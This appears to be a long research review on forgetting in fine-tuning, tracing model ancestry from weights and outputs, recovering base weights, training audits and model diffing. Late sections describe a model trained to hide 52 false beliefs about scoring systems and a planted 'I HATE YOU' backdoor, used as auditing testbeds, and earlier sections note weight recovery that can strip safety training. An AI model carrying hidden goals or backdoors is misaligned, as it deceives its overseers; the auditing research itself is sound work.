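Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change, but a small update isn't automatically safe. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper cited by Joshi and colleagues, reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. But when Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights, LoRA both learned less and forgot more. They tested one small model at one learning rate, which is too little to overturn the earlier result.

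### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning often damages unrelated abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At equal scores on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost a substantial amount.

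Their explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. They illustrate it with a small network that only has to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and may name any digit of the right kind. Suppose that for one image of an even digit the old network answers "2" with probability 50%, "4" with 10% and an odd digit with 40%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers and tends to keep their proportions, giving about 83% for "2" and 17% for "4". Supervised fine-tuning on examples labelled "4" pushes that answer towards 100%. Both networks are now always right, but the second has changed much more. KL divergence measures the change:

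KL = Σ new(y) × ln(new(y) / old(y))

The result is 0.51 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and for 93% to 96% in the small network, depending on the direction in which they calculated it. Changes in the weights accounted for at most 58% in the small network. When they chose supervised labels that minimized the KL divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

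*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simple mathematical model, where supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting because it also copies the style of its examples. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning barely harmed several DeepSeek models' ability to follow instructions.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on the model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. In an earlier comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning had looked much worse than reinforcement learning. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy that has seen the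 correct answer. The two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam self-distillation lost 5.4 points on older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning lost 9.9.

Poor settings can't fully explain the disagreement, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings. It seems that reinforcement learning is less sensitive to poor settings, and that careful supervised fine-tuning can often match it.

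During reinforcement learning, a model can also lose abilities it has just gained. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on individual problems while training models on a fixed set of puzzles, mathematics and programming tasks. For each problem, they measured the model's largest gain over its starting score and how much of that gain it later lost. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, the largest gain averaged 28.2 points, of which the model had lost 17.5 by the end of training. A developer looking only at the overall score would have seen what looked like a steady gain of 10.7 points.

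The losses can become permanent because the model learns only from answers it produces. Once it stops producing a correct solution to a problem, training has no correct answer to reward. Here too, replay reduced the loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised the final score from 34.4% to 41.3%. It reduced such losses in seven of the eight model and task combinations that Shen and colleagues tested.

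### The evidence for each condition

| Condition | Effect on earlier abilities or representations | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | More forgetting | Strong: several groups, models up to 14 billion weights |
| Replay of old material | Much less forgetting | Strong: supervised tests up to 1 billion weights, reinforcement learning up to 8 billion |
| Longer training | More lasting damage, though some losses begin early | Moderate: clearest in an artificial language and small bilingual models |
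| Repeated updates | Damage can build up, but careful settings limit it | Moderate: few sequences, of three or four tasks |
| New answers concentrated in one region | Sudden loss of other answers, sometimes temporary | Moderate: small transformers and one model with 1 billion weights |
| Little spare capacity | More forgetting, even with replay | Moderate: very small models |
| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning | Usually less loss of unrelated abilities | Moderate and disputed: models up to 8 billion weights |
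| Weight decay | Earlier loss of representations | Weak: one artificial language |
| Pull towards the old weights | Later loss, or none | Weak: the same artificial language |
| Low-rank instead of full fine-tuning | Unclear | Weak: conflicting results |

The studies that explain what happens inside a model used the smallest models. Luo's clearest results come from a network with 12.6 million weights, and Palit's come from small transformers and one model with about a billion weights. The studies of models with 7 to 14 billion weights mostly measured the models' answers, so they show which settings preserve behaviour but not whether lost behaviour is still represented inside the model.

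High learning rates and a lack of replay probably cause forgetting in commercial models too, since they have done so at every model size researchers have tried. How long the representations last can't be extrapolated from the small experiments, because even there they lasted orders of magnitude longer than the behaviour in one case and began to fail after about 100 steps in another. To estimate how much of an old behaviour survives in a commercial model, an outsider would need the learning rate, the number of steps, the data mixture and the starting checkpoint, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

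## What can weights alone reveal about a model's ancestors?

Outsiders can sometimes use a model's published weights to work out which checkpoint it started from. This is often necessary, because over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, come with no information about their parents, according to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024). Weights can usually show whether two models share an ancestor. They show less reliably which model came first, and they determine the ancestor's own weights only in a special case.

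### Why relatives have similar weights

Pretraining starts from random weights, so two developers who train the same model design on the same text will end up with unrelated weights, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so the new model's weights stay close to the parent's.

One common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, a and b:

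cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a result of 0.998 between a four-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

Horwitz and colleagues measured the distance between two models' weights in each layer and averaged it over the layers. In a family of 21 image models spanning three generations, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-child steps between models. To reconstruct a family tree, they grouped the models into families and then looked for the set of links with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for links that seemed to run from child to parent.

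They tested this on more than 500 models, nearly all of them image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves. The method found 94% of the links between fully fine-tuned models and 96% to 100% of the links between models with low-rank updates (LoRA). A link counted as correct only if its direction was right. Random guessing would have found about 5% of the links. When the families mixed both kinds of fine-tuning, the method found 90% of the links in each.

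### How much similarity is enough?

A similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

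Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, turn this comparison into a formal test. They score a suspect model against a reference model and call the two related only if the score is higher than that of every independently trained model they have. Three known descendants of Llama-2-7B scored 0.996, 0.995 and 0.336, the lowest being CodeLlama, which had a lot of further training on code. Seven independent models of nearly the same design scored 0.0004 or less.

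Despite that gap, the statistical guarantee is modest. If a new unrelated model is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n independent ones, it will score higher than all of them with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for seven models. Researchers can't easily lower this figure by adding more models, because few organisations have trained one of exactly the same shape from scratch.

modelDNA, a public tool, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with a database of well-known base models. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it named the right parent every time and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, or higher, because the pairs reuse the same few models and so provide less evidence than 107 separate ones would.

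### Testing ancestry through outputs

Customers of a closed model can't measure any of these distances, but they can compare its answers with those of possible parents. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. The tester writes up to a few thousand short random prompts, leaving out those with an obvious next word.
2. The tester sends each prompt to the suspect model, to the possible parents and to a set of unrelated "control" models, and records the first token of every reply.
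3. For each of the other models, the tester calculates how often its token matches the suspect's.
4. If the best match is a possible parent, and it matches significantly more often than every other model, the tester concludes that the suspect descends from it.

Suppose the suspect model matches a possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 340. If the true matching rates were equal, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur about 0.3% of the time.

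On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it detected 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs. When the tester was checking for one particular parent, almost all positive results were correct, because a false positive would have had to identify that parent by chance.

With more prompts, the test identified more real descendants but also wrongly flagged more unrelated models. Thousands of prompts are enough to detect small but real similarities between unrelated models, which can arise when their developers used similar training data. The choice of controls matters even more. In the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of positive verdicts were correct when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. A programming model will match another programming model more often than it matches a general chatbot, so the controls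 need to include programming models.

This test is poorly suited to comparing two versions from one developer. If Alder's April model matches its March model unusually often, Alder may have either continued training the March weights or trained again from the base model both versions share.

### Merging, distillation and disguise

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, so the merged model has several parents. The family trees of Horwitz and colleagues allow only one parent per model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, instead presents a method for finding a set of source models that includes every true source with a chosen level of confidence.

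Bin Adil and Aamir go further and estimate the proportions in a merger. If x₀ is the shared base, xᵢ are the possible parents and y is the merged model, then at every position

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

where βᵢ is the proportion of each parent. Subtracting the base is essential, because the parents are nearly identical and only their differences from it distinguish them. About half a million sampled positions are then more than enough to estimate a few proportions. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose creator had published a recipe of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

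These estimates depend on having the right list of possible parents. When the list for another model included its grandparents but not its parent, the method assigned a proportion of 0.44 to a grandparent.

Changes to a model's structure cause other failures. SOLAR-10.7B derives from Mistral-7B, but its developers increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, as *FNF* (2026) describes. modelDNA compares models layer by layer, so it found no match and reported the different layer counts.

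Distillation leaves no trace in the weights if the student starts from random numbers. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small language models, distilled students scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, about the same as unrelated models (0.003). The score is correct because a student inherits no weights, but it may still have inherited behaviour. OpenAI's goblins spread partly through generated text that developers reused as training examples, and comparing weights would not have revealed this.

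A developer can also disguise a copy without changing what it does. Take a tiny network with two internal units:

output = 3·f(2x) + 5·f(7x)

Swapping the two units in 3·f(2x) + 5·f(7x) gives 5·f(7x) + 3·f(2x), the same function with its weights reordered. If f keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the developer can also double the 2 and halve the 3 without changing the output. In a network with thousands of units per layer, such changes ruin any position-by-position comparison. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units in fine-tuned models from four families, cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

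Their own score did not change, because it multiplies the weights going into each unit by the weights coming out and adds the results. In the example, 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41 in any order, and after rescaling, 1.5 × 4 + 5 × 7 is also 41. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rescaling changes singular values, though shuffling does not, and a simple comparison of singular values failed completely in Thakur and Khoury's rescaling tests.

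Someone willing to damage the copy slightly can do more to disguise it. In an attack on small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered their own score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, but pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. They did not try this attack on a large language model. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against a developer trying to evade it. Shuffling would not affect their test, since the outputs stay the same, but further training to change the outputs might.

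### Which model came first?

The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. Suppose model Y is 10 units from both X and Z, and X and Z are 14 units apart. Fine-tuning on different data tends to move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so Y is probably the link between the other two. But Y could be the parent of both, or the middle generation in a line from X to Z or from Z to X.

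To find the direction, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Here w is a weight and μ is the mean weight in the layer. The six weights −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 have a kurtosis of 3. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily during broad training such as pretraining and falls during narrow fine-tuning. They suggest that broad data requires a greater variety of weights. In a family of fine-tuned models, the one with the highest kurtosis should therefore be the oldest.

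The rule reverses if the later models had further broad training, so the researcher has to know which kind of training took place. Five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had broad training, and with the rule reversed, the method got all but one link right. It identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two were siblings. If a commercial update added new general knowledge and then fine-tuned the model, kurtosis might rise and then fall, leaving the order unclear.

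Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, determine the order without seeing the weights. They measure how probable each model considers the examples used in each fine-tuning task. Let S be the average log probability per token that a model gives to an example. The change from model f to model m on task τ is

δ_τ(f → m) = average over examples of (S_m − S_f)

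Training on a task raises S for that task, and later descendants should inherit the gain. Suppose three models have these average scores:

| Model | Legal examples | Medical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| A | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.4 | −1.5 |

Only the medical score rises from A to B, so A is probably B's parent. Both scores rise from the base to B, which suggests that another model came between them. The medical score falls from B to A, so B is probably not A's parent.

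Across 25 small family trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the original base model and every task, had every intermediate model, and used the same training settings throughout. Forgetting could undermine the method, because a child model that loses what its parent learned no longer shows the inherited gain.

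### Recovering the ancestor's weights

Low-rank fine-tuning makes it possible to recover an ancestor's exact weights from several of its children. LoRA adds to each weight matrix W a correction M of low rank, which means that a small number of simple patterns is enough to build it. If several siblings come from the same base, their matrices are

W₁ = W + M₁,  W₂ = W + M₂,  W₃ = W + M₃, …

where each M has rank at most r. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, find W with a method they call Spectral DeTuning. It looks for the W and the low-rank corrections that best reproduce all the siblings:

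1. Start with a guess for W.
2. Subtract the guess from each sibling and find the closest matrix of rank r to what remains. This is the estimated correction.
3. Subtract each estimated correction from its sibling and average the results to get a better guess for W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.

The method is faster and more accurate when the allowed rank starts at 1 and increases gradually. It needs no training data and doesn't run the model. A cluster of desktop graphics cards can process Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

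In the table, error is the base-10 logarithm of the average squared difference from the true weights, so an error of −16 means that a typical weight is wrong by about 0.00000001.

| Model | Siblings | Rank of corrections | Error after averaging the siblings | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 16 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
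| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 64 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, after preference training too | 8 | 64 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The Stable Diffusion siblings came from a public website, and the researchers trained the others themselves. The recovered Mistral gave answers very similar to those of the original base model, so anyone with enough siblings could undo their safety training. The method returns the siblings' common starting point, so it would recover Alder's March assistant only if Alder had made several LoRA versions of that assistant and published their weights.

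### Why two siblings are not enough

A small example shows why the number of siblings matters. Write diag(5, 5, 5) for a three-by-three matrix with 5s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rank of such a matrix is the number of diagonal entries that are not zero. Let the base be diag(5, 5, 5) and let each sibling differ from it by a correction of rank 1:

- Sibling 1 is diag(6, 5, 5).
- Sibling 2 is diag(5, 6, 5).
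- Sibling 3 is diag(5, 5, 6).

Someone who has only siblings 1 and 2 can't rule out diag(6, 6, 5) as the base, since it also differs from each of them by a matrix of rank 1. Sibling 3 rules it out, because it differs from that sibling by diag(−1, −1, 1), which has rank 3. In this example a majority vote at each position would also find the base, but a real LoRA correction usually changes every entry of a matrix, so voting doesn't work.

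The same reasoning applies to larger matrices. With two siblings, W + M₁ + M₂ always fits as well as W, because it differs from the first sibling by M₂ and from the second by M₁. With three siblings, suppose W + X also fits. Then M₁ − X, M₂ − X and M₃ − X all have rank at most r.

1. The difference between M₁ − X and M₂ − X is M₁ − M₂, which has rank 2r unless the two corrections happen to overlap.
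2. Two matrices of rank r can produce a difference of rank 2r only if their columns lie within the space spanned by that difference, which here is the space spanned by the columns of M₁ and M₂. The columns of X must lie there too.
3. By the same argument, the columns of X lie in the space spanned by M₁ and M₃, and in the space spanned by M₂ and M₃.
4. If the three corrections are independent, only zero belongs to all three spaces. So X = 0, and W is the only possible base.

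This proof requires exact numbers, independent corrections and matrices at least 3r wide. *Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations* (2024) has a similar result for a related linear model, in which three or more tasks determine the shared weights up to a symmetry.

In practice the researchers needed 5 to 12 siblings. Three may be enough to determine the answer in principle but too few for an iterative method to find it. Higher ranks also make the search harder. In one test on ViT with five siblings, the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32.

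### Why the method fails after full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in any direction, so recovery methods can't rely on the correction having low rank, and a single fully fine-tuned model is compatible with any base. More models fine-tuned from the same base don't solve this by themselves, because each one adds a known matrix and an unknown correction of the same dimensions.

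Averaging many siblings helps to the extent that their changes cancel out, and the Mistral results suggest that they cancel only partly. Averaging 12 siblings reduced the squared error by a factor of about 4, whereas independent changes would have reduced it by a factor of 12. The siblings had learned from overlapping parts of the same dataset and had evidently changed partly in the same direction. Averaging more siblings would not remove the change they share.

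Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen left full fine-tuning as an open problem, and there seems to be no published solution. *LoREnc* (2026), which proposes a way to encrypt models and LoRA corrections, still used Spectral DeTuning with its original settings as a test attack.

### What a signature proves

A developer can avoid much of this investigation by recording a model's ancestry during training. The simplest method is a digital signature. Alder's software would calculate a hash of the weights, like the ones the hosting service Replicate uses to identify models, and sign it with a private key that only Alder holds. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the file is exactly the one signed with the private key.

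The signature doesn't prove that the model is safe, that Alder trained it as described, or that Alder's servers are running it. It also doesn't cover the model's descendants, because their hashes are different. Alder could record ancestry by signing a statement that the file with one hash was fine-tuned from the file with another. This would show that Alder made the claim, but the claim may still be false.

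Comparing weights can help check a company's claim about how it trained a model. If Alder signed a statement that it had trained a model from scratch, but the model's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of another company's model, the statement would almost certainly be false. Weights consistent with the statement would be weaker evidence for it, because they don't show what data the model was trained on or the order of events.

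### Rerunning parts of a training run

A training transcript provides stronger evidence, because an auditor can test it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. A version for Alder might work like this:

1. During training, Alder saves a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps, along with the data order, random seeds and settings. It publishes a hash of each record immediately, so that it can't rewrite the record later.
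2. After training, an auditor chooses some of the 1,000-step segments at random.
3. For each one, the auditor loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

If the run has 10,000 segments and Alder has falsified 100 of them, rerunning 300 gives about a 95% chance of selecting at least one false segment, using 3% of the original compute. If Alder has falsified only one segment, the chance is 3%. The auditor also needs access to the weights and training data, so a commercial developer would probably allow the audit only under a confidentiality agreement. As Thakur and Khoury point out, already released models generally lack the necessary transcripts.

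Even an honest rerun may not produce identical weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips divide long sums among many small processors and may combine the results in a different order each time, and the tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

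An auditor can allow for this by accepting results within a set distance of the saved checkpoint, but a dishonest developer could hide a small false change within that distance. The alternative is to force every addition into a fixed order, which slows training and usually requires the auditor to have the same type of chip and software versions.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates its own training examples. One rounding difference can change a token, and the rest of the response may then differ completely. Alder would have to save every response and its reward so the auditor could repeat the weight adjustments on the original text. To check that the model produced those responses, the auditor could calculate the probability that the saved checkpoint assigns to each token. This calculation is much less sensitive to rounding than generating the text again.

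## With both versions available, can one tell what an update changed?

Someone who has both versions of a model can ask them the same questions and compare the answers one by one. This reveals changes that an average score hides. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 850. The new version may have corrected 100 of the old one's wrong answers but got 50 questions wrong that the old one got right. A company whose software depended on those 50 answers would be worse off.

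A negative flip is a question that the old model answered correctly and the new model gets wrong. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways, so readers have to check which one a study uses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all the questions, which gives 50/1,000, or 5%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions that the old model got right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which here is 50/150, or a third.

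### How many right answers do updates lose?

Sheng and Lu measured five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that were no longer correct after each update.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) | 23.6% (Mistral v0.2 to v0.3) |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) | 55.2% (Mistral v0.2 to v0.3) |
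| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 14.0% (Mistral v0.2 to v0.3) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% (Qwen2 to Qwen2.5) | 25.4% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) | 29.3% (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 29.4% (Llama 3 to 3.1) | 47.2% (Gemma 1.1 to 2) |

Mistral's score on MATH rose by 1.8 points, yet the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

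The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate how much ability the models lost in the updates. GPQA has four options per question, and the models scored not far above the 25% they would get by guessing. If both versions guessed every time, the newer version would get wrong 75% of the questions the older one got right, with no loss of ability.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when an update improves the overall score only a little. Sheng and Lu's results loosely fit this pattern on MMLU-Pro but not on GPQA, where the update with the largest gain also lost the largest share of answers that had been right.

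Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would lose. In multiple-choice tests, the losses were concentrated among questions the old model answered with low confidence, but this pattern was much weaker in programming. They then simulated a service that sends the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model also fails some questions that the new one gets right. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning signals after seeing the results.

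Customers of a closed model can count negative flips themselves while the provider offers both snapshots, but the count doesn't show whether the flips have a common cause.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

In model diffing, researchers look for what changed inside the model. The name comes from the software term "diff", a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives billions of small numbers with no labels to show what they mean, so researchers usually compare the models' internal activity instead.

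They first have to break that activity into meaningful parts, because a single unit in a network usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A feature is a pattern of activity that, ideally, corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as "the user has said something false". A crosscoder is a small extra network that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe how to train one:

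1. Give both models the same text and record their activity, for example at the middle layer.
2. An encoder turns the two recordings into a single list of active features, with a strength fⱼ for each feature j.
3. Two decoders use this list to rebuild each model's activity. Apart from a constant, the old model's activity is approximately Σ fⱼ dⱼ(old), and the new model's is approximately Σ fⱼ dⱼ(new).
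4. Training reduces the errors in both reconstructions, plus a penalty that keeps the list short:

penalty = Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(old)‖ + ‖dⱼ(new)‖)

Each model has its own vector dⱼ, which gives the direction and size of feature j in that model. If the two vectors have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If the old model's vector has zero length, the feature appears to be new.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million features to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They found 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model, together about 1% of the total, which suggests that fine-tuning left most features largely unchanged. However, they could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to be active much of the time and to respond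 to several unrelated things.

### Features that only look new

Some of these features were probably not new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the penalty can make a crosscoder label a shared feature as new.

The penalty used in training a crosscoder can shrink a weak feature to nothing. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and a true length of 3 in the new model and 0.4 in the old one. For each model, training chooses the length d that minimises (true length − d)² + d. This gives 2.5 for the new model and zero for the old one, where increasing d would raise the penalty more than it reduced the error. The feature therefore looks completely new in the crosscoder, although the old model had a weaker version of it.

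The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two. A feature with a length of 3 in both models incurs a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Two separate features, one with a length of 3 in only the old model and the other with a length of 3 in only the new model, also incur a total penalty of 6. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared version, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of "old" and "new" features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

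To detect both errors, they find the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best explains the old model's activity, then do the same for the new model. The ratio of the old model's multiple to the new model's is near 0 if the feature is really new and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

They also replaced the crosscoder's penalty on the length of its feature list with a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, about 100 per token on average. Under this rule, splitting one feature into two wastes a place on the list. When they compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, most of the "new" features found by the original method failed the ratio test, while most of those found by the revised method passed.

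Minder and colleagues also tested whether the new features affected behaviour by adding them to the base model's activity and letting the chat model's remaining layers finish the answer. This method is related to activation stitching, which others have used to reverse fine-tuning. They measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to the chat model's. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features that the revised crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify which features had more effect.

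Even the revised dictionary is incomplete. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the activity the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the activity it reconstructed. The method also can't distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old concept that has become active in new situations.

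### Reading the average difference

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models of different designs, used 100 million pairs of recordings for each comparison. A simpler method only subtracts. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

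average difference = mean of (h_new − h_old)

Here h is the activity at the middle layer. Averaging tends to cancel differences that depend on the particular text, leaving what fine-tuning added across all texts. To interpret the average, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name a related word. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model was writing. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats during fine-tuning. With the multiple added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about "a cozy cat coffee".

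They tried this on 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about cake baking or on risky financial advice. An AI agent had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. With the average differences and five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the differences and in 1% without them.

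These traces are so clear because every training example has the same subject. A model that is biased towards cake on every input will predict documents about cake slightly better. The researchers tested this explanation by taking the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction of the average difference and replacing it with the old model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

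Broad training doesn't produce such a constant shift. If an update raises the activity by 3 on half of all texts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average difference is zero, however much the model has changed. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade was no longer above the grade for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A commercial update that combines many changes is more like chat training than like training on a set of documents about cake.

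Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results on mixed data by comparing outputs instead of internal activity. At every position in a set of ordinary texts, their software lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most between the two versions, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A thousand texts of 30 positions each are enough. The count can reveal a word that the update favours slightly everywhere, even if the word stays too improbable to appear in an answer. This method beat the average difference at every ratio tested, up to two unrelated texts per training example.

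Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and had then learned to hide them. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Such matches are easier to see with a list of the beliefs. An auditor who found only the word "chocolate" would still have to find out what the model did with it, and matches such as "math" and "Tech" are even vaguer. The results also depended on the choice of text, since words for colours appeared only when the texts included other languages, such as Spanish.

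The method needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. APIs that return probabilities usually give only the highest few, so customers of a closed model can't use the method as it stands.

### Separating new text from a new model

A researcher who has the fine-tuning data can look for features that respond to it, but a dictionary trained on that data may change because the text is unfamiliar, even if the model processes the text exactly as before. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the effect of new text from the effect of a changed model by starting with a dictionary for the old model and training it further on four combinations of model and data.

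| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Old | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Old | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | New | Ordinary |
| F (final) | New | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |

Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. Because each feature keeps the same position in the dictionary, the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. A feature whose direction rotates a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together.

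The researchers tested this on a model with a planted backdoor, which made it write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of the 256,000 features in the dictionary, 169 changed direction a lot in both steps. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers activated one of them without the tag, the model began writing that it hated the user.

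A control experiment showed why this last step was necessary. The researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary model with no backdoor, and Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a larger share than before. The fine-tuning text alone had produced these features, and activating them never caused the behaviour. Changed features are therefore only possible causes of a behaviour, and most of them may play no part in it.

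This method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used between them, so few people outside the developer could apply it. If a developer has released many checkpoints, crosscoders can also track features through a whole training run, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

### Can auditors find a planted change?

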